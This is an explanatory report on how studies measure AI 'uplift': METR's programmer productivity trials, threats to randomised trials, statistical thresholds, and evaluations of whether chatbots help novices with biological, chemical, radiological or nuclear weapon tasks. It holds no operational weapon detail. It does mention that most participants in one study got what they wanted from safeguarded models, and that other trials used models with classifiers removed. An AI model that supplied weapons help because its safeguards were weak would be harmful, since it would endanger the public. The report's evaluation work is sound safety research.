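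The slowdown is surprising because developers who were allowed to use AI could also work without it. If they had known when AI would save time, having the option should hardly have slowed them down. The trial therefore measured their judgement about when to use AI as well as how useful the AI was.

One objection is that the setting was unusual. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code. AI may help a newcomer much more than it helps such developers. Becker and colleagues accept this, and say that their results do not imply that AI is useless in other settings. They also criticise an experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster, because the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably similar to much of the model's training data.

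Another objection is that the developers had too little experience with the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and the basic training METR gave them may not replace months of practice. Becker and colleagues examined 21 such features of the study that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, with mixed or no evidence on the other ten. They could not completely rule out that some part of the experimental setup had produced the result.

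The developers also reported their own working times. They recorded their screens so the researchers could check whether they had followed the rules, but the researchers labelled only 29% of the hours in detail.

Finally, time is only one part of productivity, as Nate Rush, one of the lead researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, an article published by IBM. Three company trials covered in Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) show how much the choice of outcome matters. Across 4,867 developers, those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. Becker and colleagues warn that counts of finished work can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if AI leads people to split a job into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin flip.

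However, the outcome measured may not explain the whole difference. Less experienced developers gained more in the company trials, and METR studied experts, so both results can be right.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but this time there were problems with the design. METR (2026) reported in February that 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, had submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new ones (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

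METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

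To see how withheld tasks distort the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and halves the time for the other two, so it saves 2 hours out of 20, or 10%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures no saving. Random assignment cannot fix this, because the developer withholds the other two tasks before assignment takes place.

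Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This assumes that developers held back the tasks on which AI actually helps most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since developers there badly misjudged the effect of AI. However, people who overestimate how much AI helps overall may still know which tasks it suits best. METR's conclusion is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it.

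*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a discussion forum, starts from a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One calculation gives 20%, but the author chose inputs that favour a high speed-up to see how much selection could matter.

METR has considered several changes to the design. It could run shorter and better-paid experiments, so that developers are more willing to work without AI. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back but make the tasks less realistic than their own work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then have less reason to hide particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason not to take part, and the trial would need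 more people to detect the same effect.

Surveys avoid these difficulties because nobody has to work without AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of their data in an afternoon when the project hardly needed one.

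Both figures are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so those who answered may differ from those who did not.

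METR's latest report on the subject, dated 5 November 2026, is about Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

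This comparison is between a company and its own past, with no group working without AI. METR acknowledges that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The report addresses a question that no trial of individual programmers could answer, but it gives much weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

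### Other threats and their remedies

Many uplift studies are never published, or are published without details of what went wrong. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, therefore interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 studies, six of them in biology. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviewees' remedies come from experience, and the paper did not test how well they work.

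Researchers often worry that people in the control arm will use AI anyway, which would make the AI appear less useful. This is a bigger risk than in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, while patients usually can't get a trial drug elsewhere. Suppose that using AI adds 10 points to a person's score, and that 90% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm use it. The intention-to-treat difference is then 10 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 7 points, compared with 9 points if nobody in the control arm used AI.

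Interviewees suggested lending the control arm restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network and monitoring participants. Some also suggested removing people who broke the rules, or letting people confess without penalty after the study. But the people who cheat may be those who were struggling, in which case removing them would raise the control arm's average and make the AI look less useful. It is safer to analyse everyone first and use the information about cheating in a second estimate.

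Bonuses for good results, which researchers offer to make people try harder, also make cheating more tempting.

In a class or an office, people with a chatbot may pass on what they learn to those without one, even if everyone follows the rules. Researchers can keep the two groups apart or randomly assign whole classes or teams, though a trial of 20 teams gives much less precise results than a trial of 200 people working separately.

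The threat most specific to AI is that the system may change during the study. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it had previously accepted. When a study compares two chatbots, the comparison can still be fair if an update reaches both arms at the same time, but the result no longer applies to a single version of either chatbot. If the update reaches some participants before others, the difference between arms may partly reflect who got which version. The best remedy is access to a fixed version throughout the study, which only the developer can guarantee.

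Differences in participants' skill with AI are another problem. An interviewee at an AI company expected that a complete novice would gain little from a chatbot but might do much better after six months of practice. Researchers can measure skill beforehand and stratify by it, or give everyone an introduction, but they still have to decide which skill level matters. A study of today's typical users may not predict well what people will do with the same model in two years, and decisions about releasing a model often depend on that later use.

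Dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. If the weakest participants in the control arm give up because the task is too hard without AI, the average score of those who remain will be higher, and the AI will seem to help less than it does. Researchers should report how many people left each arm and try to collect outcomes from those who stopped early.

It is increasingly unclear what "without AI" means. Some search engines now use AI to produce their results, and METR's first trial allowed search engines in its no-AI condition. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so a trial always compares one set of tools with another. Paskov and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the control group could use and why that is the right comparison for the decision being made.

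When it is no longer realistic to have a group without AI, researchers can compare people who have a new model with people who have the previous one. This measures only what the new model adds over the previous one. Companies that release a product in stages could also compare people who already have access with those still waiting. That comparison is sound only if the order in which people get access is unrelated to their ability or interest.

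### How much evidence is enough

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, turns much of this advice into 33 guidelines, from defining the population and choosing the primary outcome to sharing the data. They include a template for stating a result, which requires the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. In this form, METR's first result would be a much narrower claim than "AI slows programmers down". It would read roughly that, for 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects in early 2025, permission to use AI increased completion time by 19% (interval 2% to 39%), compared with no generative AI.

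The most demanding guideline sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect, and researchers in many fields treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The guidelines give two reasons for the stricter threshold. Early studies set precedents for the field, and researchers can analyse their data in many ways, any of which can produce a false positive. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm.

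The stricter threshold requires larger trials. For two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The value of a is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005. The value of b depends on the desired chance of detecting the effect, and is 0.84 for 80%. The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is little earlier evidence.

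| True effect (standard deviations) | People per arm, threshold 0.05 | People per arm, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |

The stricter threshold requires about 70% more people. Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts requires about four times that larger sample, or nearly 1,200 people per arm for an effect of 0.3.

Few uplift studies are this large. The median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues was 110 people. Split evenly between two arms, a trial of that size would detect an effect of 0.3 about 35% of the time at the usual threshold and about 11% at the stricter one. METR's first result would not meet the stricter threshold. Its confidence interval, if it is the usual 95% interval, implies a p-value of roughly 0.03, which researchers following the guidelines would call suggestive. The fall in correct answers among the consultants does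 meet the stricter threshold, with a p-value of 0.002 for GPT-4 alone and a smaller one for GPT-4 with training.

Whether a stricter threshold is worth running a larger trial depends on which mistake is worse. A company deciding whether to buy an AI tool loses money if it acts on a false positive. In trials that test whether AI helps people do something dangerous, such as the biology trials, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. A strict threshold makes such misses more likely unless the trial is larger, so a small trial that fails to reach 0.005 is not evidence of safety. To support a claim that AI makes no important difference, researchers have to decide in advance what size of effect would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes effects that large.

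The guidelines themselves still need testing, because nobody has yet checked whether AI studies that follow them produce more reliable results.

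## Why studies of AI help with weapons-related tasks differ

AI developers and governments want to know whether a chatbot could help someone without specialist training make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Researchers can't test this directly, so they measure performance on substitute tasks, such as laboratory exercises, biology tests and written plans. Published results range from no measurable help to a fourfold improvement. The studies differ in who took part, what the comparison group could use, what counted as success and what rule the researchers used to draw conclusions from the scores. These differences explain much of the variation in results.

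The largest public laboratory trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Three of the trial's five laboratory tasks made up a core sequence that stood in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed this sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

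*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from AI in a study done entirely on computers. The company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran the study with university researchers. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

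Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's pre-release test of one of its own models in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In the test, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. Under the study's decision rule, the model gave meaningful help in the radiological domain but not in the other three.

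The smallest study is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common biological procedure over three days.

| Study | Participants | Comparison group could use | Main outcome | Result |
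|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completing three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Computer-based study | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Accuracy on eight problem sets | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Written plans | 527 non-experts | Search engine | Experts' ratings of the plans | Rule met in one of four domains |
| Laboratory pilot | 10 employees | Internet, plus staff help when stuck | Completing one procedure at the first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |

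### The people and the comparison group

Studies differ in whom they count as novices. Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods, but 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. In three of its four domains, Amazon required at least one relevant college-level course and excluded people with much more training than that. Gupta and colleagues argue that someone with no training could not act on a model's advice, while a trained scientist might not need it.

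This is a sensible way to find the people whom AI might newly enable, but the result applies only to them. Trials with experts would answer a different question, but Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, expects them to be much harder to run. In a post published by METR (2026), he writes that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is difficult to define when the work is new.

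The computer-based study used different designs for two groups. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy did the written tests over two months, and the researchers had them alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, mostly one each, either with AI or without it. The written tests can produce hundreds of answers, but they all come from the same ten people, and some participants had earlier experience of evaluating language models. The written tests therefore give precise information about this group but much less about novices in general.

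The comparison group could use the internet in all the studies, so the studies measure what AI adds to an ordinary search. They differed in how well they kept AI from that group. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in its comparison group said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told participants not to use AI and tracked use of their own platform, but could not rule out use elsewhere. AI use by the comparison group would normally shrink the measured benefit, so it is unlikely to explain a fourfold gain.

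The Los Alamos pilot had an unusual baseline because staff offered help to anyone who got stuck, whether or not they were using AI. Some of the internet group's successes may therefore be due to staff help, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating that group's success rate as the true baseline.

The models' safeguards also differed. Active Site gave people models without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so its trial measured what a novice could get from a model if that safeguard failed. Participants in the computer-based study used models with safeguards, though 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

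### What counts as success

A written test requires only the right answer, while laboratory work also requires a person to choose the materials, handle the equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. That difference alone could produce a large gain from AI help in one study and none in another.

Even on the computer-based problems, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, as in the medical scenarios at Oxford. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test, which involved solving problems in virology experiments, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Some of those models were newer than the ones the novices had, so the way novices used AI doesn't explain the whole gap.

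Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or consult colleagues, so their scores reflect quick, unaided work rather than the best that specialists can do.

Reporting the result as a ratio also makes the studies look further apart. Accuracy can rise fourfold only if it starts at 25% or lower. Several of the tests require a person to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. Starting scores this low make very large ratios possible. In the laboratory, by contrast, 55.3% of the internet arm passed the easiest of the three core tasks, so no AI system could have raised that rate to more than 1.8 times its level. The AI arm's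 rate was 68.8%, or 1.25 times as high.

In the laboratory trial, whether AI appeared to help depends on how much of the work participants had to finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the comparison arm completed the step. The AI arm also passed the easiest core task about six days sooner. These analyses were partly exploratory, and completing more steps does not mean completing the task. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, which is plausible, but the eight-week trial was too short to test it.

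The result also depended on which participants were counted. On the easiest core task, the intention-to-treat comparison gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and the p-value was 0.025. A reader could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. The intention-to-treat result is more trustworthy because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

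The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants, and its estimate of how much AI helped depends on which outcome is used. At the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final laboratory test confirmed that the procedure had worked for three people with ChatGPT and two without. Success was therefore 3, 1.3 or 1.5 times as common with ChatGPT by these three measures. With so few participants, one person's result can change any of these ratios substantially.

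### What 153 people can detect

Hong and colleagues planned Active Site's trial for a much larger effect than they found. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Both success rates were far lower, leaving nine successes in the whole trial.

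How large a trial would it take to detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%? For two equal arms, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.066 and 0.132, this gives 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per arm, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. The stricter p-value threshold of 0.005 that the 33 guidelines for AI trials recommend would require about 540.

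The trial's own test was one-sided, so it checked only for an improvement with AI, which made one somewhat easier to detect. Even so, ten successes in the AI arm against five in the internet arm would not have been significant. The AI arm would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet arm's rate. Hong and colleagues estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly explains that when only about 6% of participants succeed, one or two lucky ones can swing the result. The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both an AI system that cuts success to about a quarter and one that multiplies it by more than two and a half.

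Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions and gives a probability for each possible size of effect. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are a small basis for a claim about a typical one. For the core sequence as a whole, rather than a single task, the same model gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

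The trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but almost none against a modest one. It is therefore too strong to say that AI did not help, or to say that it helped by 40%, since the range includes the possibility of no effect.

Like the researchers, forecasters expected more successes than there were. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the results came out. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) came closest, at 8% and 16%. If specialists misjudge the baseline by this much, researchers need a sizeable pilot before they can choose a sample size.

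An older study, published in 2024 by the American think tank RAND, had the same weakness in a more severe form. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). But with 15 teams split as evenly as possible, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations. Most useful tools have smaller effects than that, so the study could not rule out a moderate benefit even from the models of 2023.

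Small studies can also produce large gains. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial by Anthropic with 8 to 10 people per condition, which reported a gain of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few people, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

### Why AI helped so little in the laboratory

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and watching rather than reading. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

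Wrong advice was another obstacle. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials on one of the harder tasks. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people in the internet arm, but were right about as often. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

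In *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

How long the trial's result will hold depends on why the novices failed. If they failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, a more knowledgeable chatbot would not help them much. If they failed because the chatbot was wrong, a more accurate one might help, and the result from mid-2025 would be weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

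The participants may also have used the models badly. Although everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before the trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. A photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Righetti suggests that trials like this one may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools built on the same models.

There is some evidence against this. On the easiest core task, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed. But participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. An extra arm with much longer training in using AI would be a better test.

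### How Amazon's rule shapes its verdict

Amazon's study had over three times as many participants as Active Site's, and a more elaborate way of reaching a conclusion. It divided the people in each domain into three groups. The first wrote a plan without the model and returned on a second day to revise it with the model. The second wrote a plan without the model and did not return. The third wrote a plan with the model from the start. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, slightly more than the 527 in its text.)

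This gives two estimates. The effect on writing a new plan is the difference between the third group's scores and the first-day scores of the other two groups. The effect on revision is the change in the first group's scores between the two days.

Nobody revised a plan without the model, which seriously weakens the revision estimate but not the writing estimate. Participants had four more hours and a second look at their own work, and either could improve a plan, so some of the apparent effect of AI may come from having another day.

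Experts scored each plan on many features, such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. For a domain to show "material uplift", at least one score had to meet two conditions in both comparisons. The gain had to be statistically significant, after a correction that makes the threshold stricter when a study tests many scores, and it had to be at least 10% of the scale, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

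Requiring a minimum effect size is a good idea, since a large study can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. But combining the requirements makes the rule much stricter than "10%" sounds. Suppose the model's true effect on one score is exactly one point in both comparisons. In each, the measured effect will fall below one point about half the time by chance. If the two comparisons were independent, both would reach one point only a quarter of the time, even before testing for significance. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because both comparisons use the first group's original plans and each domain has several scores that could meet the rule.

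Statistical significance can be harder to reach than a material effect size. Suppose a study corrects for 20 scores, which lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. If 45 people write with the model and 90 write without it, an effect has to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being significant. If the standard deviation of a score is two points, that is 1.4 points, so the rule would often miss an effect large enough to count as material.

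The requirement to pass both comparisons also matters. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one domain, the two estimates differed significantly from zero in opposite directions. A joint rule counts this as no material uplift, even if the model makes new plans much better. In the chemical domain, the model's help with revising the operational parts of plans came close to the threshold, but the plans' technical quality did not improve. In the radiological domain, the paper emphasises a gain in the technical quality of new plans. If a clear gain in either comparison had been enough, the radiological verdict would have been the same, and the chemical result would have fallen just short of the threshold.

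Amazon also applied other criteria, and they give different verdicts on the same plans.

| Criterion | Domains that met it |
|---|---|
| A score passes the joint rule | Radiological |
| Experts rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level | All four |
| At least 70% of plans involved technical instruction from the model | All four |
| Estimated chance of carrying out the plan exceeds a historical rate | Radiological |
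| Estimated chance of mass casualties exceeds a historical rate | Chemical and radiological (not assessed for nuclear) |

Only the first criterion measures uplift. The others examine plans that people wrote or revised with the model, and do not compare them with plans made without it. A headline could accurately give the alarming result, that the model gave expert-level instruction in every domain, or the reassuring one, that three of the four domains showed no material uplift.

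The results in the last two rows depend heavily on the historical rates. In the chemical domain, the plans scored 11% on both measures, but the threshold was 55% for one and 3% for the other. The results also depend on how the experts' scores are combined. Technical experts gave the biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, and experts on terrorist operations gave them 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, but the average of the two would have been well above it.

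The radiological finding is the study's most robust, because that domain met every criterion. The findings for the other three domains depend much more on the rule. In those domains, the study did not confirm material uplift, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

All the scores are also predictions, since nobody carried out the plans and doing so would be unethical. A plan that convinces an expert may still fail in a laboratory. Participants in Active Site's study often failed there when they followed advice that looked plausible.

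### Describing what people do or testing a hypothesis

Based on their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead watch participants closely and record where they make mistakes, what kind they make, and how the AI system contributed.

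In early sessions observed by Romero-Severson and colleagues, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and the volunteers also found it distracting. A success rate alone would not have revealed either problem. The researchers suggest that this weakness could become a safeguard, for example if models refused to give specific instructions for certain laboratory equipment.

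Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, because otherwise AI has no room to help. The core sequence in the Active Site trial left plenty of room for improvement, but successes were so rare that a modest gain was almost impossible to detect. They also recommend splitting a task into segments and letting people continue after they fail one, which would recover some of the lost information.

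Their alternative to a power calculation is less convincing. It is a rule of thumb that sets the minimum size of the AI group at one divided by the probability that a real attacker would give up after a recent failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, which is meant to let the study detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But there is no reason for the chance that an attacker gives up to equal the chance that AI leads to success. Also, if 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one success. A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

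Gupta and colleagues take the opposite position, that researchers should set measurable criteria before collecting data so that nobody can explain away an inconvenient result afterwards. Without a fixed rule, a developer could emphasise whichever of Amazon's scores suited it.

The disagreement is partly about what the studies are for. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers do not currently use them to make a single yes-or-no decision. Amazon, however, came close to using its study that way. After the radiological result, it changed the model's training and content filters before wider release, then tested again and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A company in that position needs to know in advance what result would make it act, and it cannot learn that from a detailed description of ten people.

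But a threshold does not explain a result. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began and also kept the participants' chat logs. Registering the outcome prevented the researchers from presenting their most favourable analysis as the main finding, and the logs let others investigate why people had failed. Researchers have to choose between testing a registered outcome and describing what happened only when a study is too small to do both. For a study like the Los Alamos pilot, description is the better choice.

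Righetti would go further and have companies decide before a trial which results should trigger stronger safeguards. Since safeguards take months to build, he wants companies to start on them before a trial shows they are needed. He also proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Romero-Severson and colleagues disagree with him about statistics, but they also propose using a few large studies to build cheaper tests.

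Forecasters can also commit in advance to how a result should change their beliefs. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the Active Site result. Their median was 0.7% for a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% without it completed the core tasks. These are opinions about a very rare event, and they could all be wrong.

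Deciding in advance how large an effect would matter also lets researchers work out how many people a trial needs. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes only about 50 people per arm. METR's post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy. Detecting that rise from a baseline of 6.6% takes about 80 people per arm. Active Site's trial had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other, which was far too few to detect a doubling but about enough to detect the kind of rise that Righetti thinks should worry policymakers.

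## Why human raters disagree

Many evaluations depend on raters, the people who score or label an AI system's output or a participant's work. In Amazon's study of attack plans, the conclusion about the biological plans depended on which experts' ratings were counted. Some disagreement among raters is error that researchers should remove, and some is information about the output or the people judging it.

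### Sources of disagreement

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with asthma to see a doctor today, and researchers ask several people whether the reply is safe. Raters may disagree about whether "see a doctor" includes going to the emergency department. Some may judge the medical advice and others the tone. One rater may be an emergency physician, and another may no longer be reading carefully. These causes all produce the same mixture of "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but each needs a different response.

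| Source | Error or information? | How a study can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous output | Information about the output | All kinds of raters split on the same outputs, and more context reduces the split |
| Vague or misread instructions | Error | Clearer instructions change the labels |
| Strictness | Error if different people rate different systems, otherwise information | One rater flags nearly everything another flags, and more |
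| Expertise | Error if the question has a checkable answer | Some raters do worse on items with known answers |
| Background and values | Information | Group differences persist under clear instructions and recur with new raters |
| Inattention and fatigue | Error | Raters answer very fast, repeat one answer, or get worse late in a session |
| Change of mind | Mostly error | The same person labels the same output differently the second time |

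Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy for each cause of disagreement in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. If raters misunderstand the task, researchers should improve training and checks. If the written policy is unclear, they should rewrite it. If people hold different views about harm, someone has to decide how to take those views into account.

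Unclear policies and differing values are hard to separate as causes of disagreement. A policy against "offensive language" leaves open whether someone may quote such language to teach about it. Adding a sentence to settle this would make raters agree more, but writing it means choosing between views about harm. Higher agreement after the change therefore doesn't prove that the raters had only been confused.

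If many people rate the same outputs, a statistical model can separate some of the sources. The simplest version is

rating = overall average + rater effect + output effect + remainder

The rater effect is how strict a person is across all outputs, and the output effect is how harmful an output seems to raters in general. The remaining variation includes one person's particular objection to one output. If each person rates each output only once, it also includes slips and changes of mind. To separate these from settled opinions, researchers have to show some outputs to the same person twice. If a person's two labels differ about as often as two people's labels do, most of the apparent difference of opinion is noise.

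Strict raters do little harm to a comparison when everyone rates both systems, because they mark both down. If strict people rate one system and lenient people the other, the difference in scores may come entirely from the raters. But researchers who want to know what share of users would object to an output should keep the strict raters, since some users are strict too.

Stress might also affect ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes controlled studies that compare people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, but it reports no results. A full test would need records of individual raters and their working conditions, which are not public.

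### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. It can be misleading, because two people who label at random will also agree on some outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

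Suppose two raters label 100 outputs as follows.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 2 | 3 |
| Rater A: harmless | 3 | 92 |

The two raters agree on 94 of the 100 outputs, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.94. Each calls 5% of outputs harmful, so by chance they would both say "harmful" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both say "harmless" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, for a total chance agreement of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

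Two raters can agree on 94% of outputs and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, if harmful outputs are rare. Suppose each rater labels 95 of 100 outputs harmless. They would agree on about 90 by chance, which leaves little room to do better. If they agree on 94, then when one calls an output harmless, the other agrees 97% of the time (92 of 95), but when one calls an output harmful, the other agrees only 40% of the time (2 of 5). For a study meant to find harmful outputs, the 40% matters more than the overall agreement rate, which obscures it.

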